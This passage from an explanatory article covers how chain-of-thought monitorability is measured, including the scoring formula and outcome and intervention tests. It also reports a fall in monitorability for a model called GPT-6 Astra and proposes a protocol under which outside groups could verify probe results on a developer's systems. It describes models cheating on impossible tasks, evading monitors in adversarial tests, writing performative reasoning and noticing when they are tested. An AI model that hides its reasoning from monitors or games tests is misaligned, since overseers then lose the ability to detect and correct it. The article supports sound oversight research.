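- **Outcome property:** the result itself establishes what the model did. If the model passes the tests on an impossible programming task, for example, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of that.

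The main score multiplies the share of cases with the property in which the monitor detects it by the share of cases without the property that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 95% scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25. For intervention tests, Guan and colleagues lower the required detection rate to the share of cases that the intervention must have caused, such as the 71% in the earlier hint example.

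Written reasoning can score high without matching the model's internal process. Guan and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication in which the model leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also notes that reasoning can be useful evidence for a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

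In the "New World Order" trace, for example, a monitor that read the whole text would correctly identify B as the model's choice. The text would pass that test even though it read as undecided long after the probe had detected B.

Outsiders can run part of this evaluation because OpenAI has released most of the datasets and the scoring code, but they still need access to a model's full written reasoning. When Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with others, they left out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because those models' APIs return only summaries of the reasoning.

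OpenAI also found that a monitor does better if someone asks the model a follow-up question, such as whether it meaningfully used the hint. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. A customer of a closed model would also see only the reply.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that reinforcement learning, at the scale used then, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's finding that Astra can do much more without written reasoning is consistent with that result.

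Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed the model to do so. OpenAI says its other tests show that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests, mostly because its reasoning was shorter and left out evidence the monitor needed. On most tasks, the difference shrank or disappeared when the two models' traces were equally long.

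These results don't establish that Astra engages in more performative reasoning, and shorter traces could even mean less of it. Monitorability can fall while the gap between the written reasoning and the internal answer shrinks. For example, a model that recognises the meaning of "New World Order" and answers at once writes no misleading deliberation, but it also gives a monitor no reasoning to examine.

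### Dividing the work with the developer

None of these substitute methods measures when the internal answer settles. But an outside group could direct that measurement without receiving the activations. The following protocol is a proposal, and only some of its parts have precedents.

1. The outside group writes the test before anyone collects results. It fixes the questions, the text monitor, the probe design, the controls and the rule for excluding traces. It also sets a threshold, for example counting a trace as performative if the probe gives the final answer at least 90% probability five or more steps before the monitor can name it, and never drops below 90% afterwards.
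2. The group deposits this plan and its code with a third party, and withholds the test questions until the developer has trained the probes on other questions.
3. The developer runs the deployed model, records its activations and applies the probes. It also runs the agreed controls and forces answers at the agreed points.
4. The developer returns the probe's probabilities and the monitor's reading at every step, together with the final answers, all control results and a count of failed runs.
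5. The outside group then draws a random sample of traces, and the developer provides their full text. The group runs its own monitor on them and publishes the result whether or not it favours the developer.

The developer keeps the activations and most of the traces, which reduces the risk of copying. The random sample lets the group check the text scores. If the developer's monitor readings were wrong on 10% of traces, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those traces about 99.5% of the time.

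OpenAI already runs monitorability tests on its own models and publishes the results, and it has released much of the code. It has also let outside evaluators read unsummarized reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought for two. But Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. A fixed plan would need to include access to every model being compared, not only the newest.

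Under this protocol, outsiders would still have to trust that the developer tested the same model that customers use, reported every run and supplied the original text. They would also have to trust that the developer had not trained the model against the probe.

The probe scores are the hardest part to verify, because the outside group can't recalculate them without the activations. As a partial check, the developer could run the same code on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, and the group could repeat that run on its own machines. The scores should match closely. A match would show that the developer can run the procedure correctly, but not that it reported the closed model's results honestly. To verify those results, an inspector would have to watch the run on the developer's machines or repeat some of it there.
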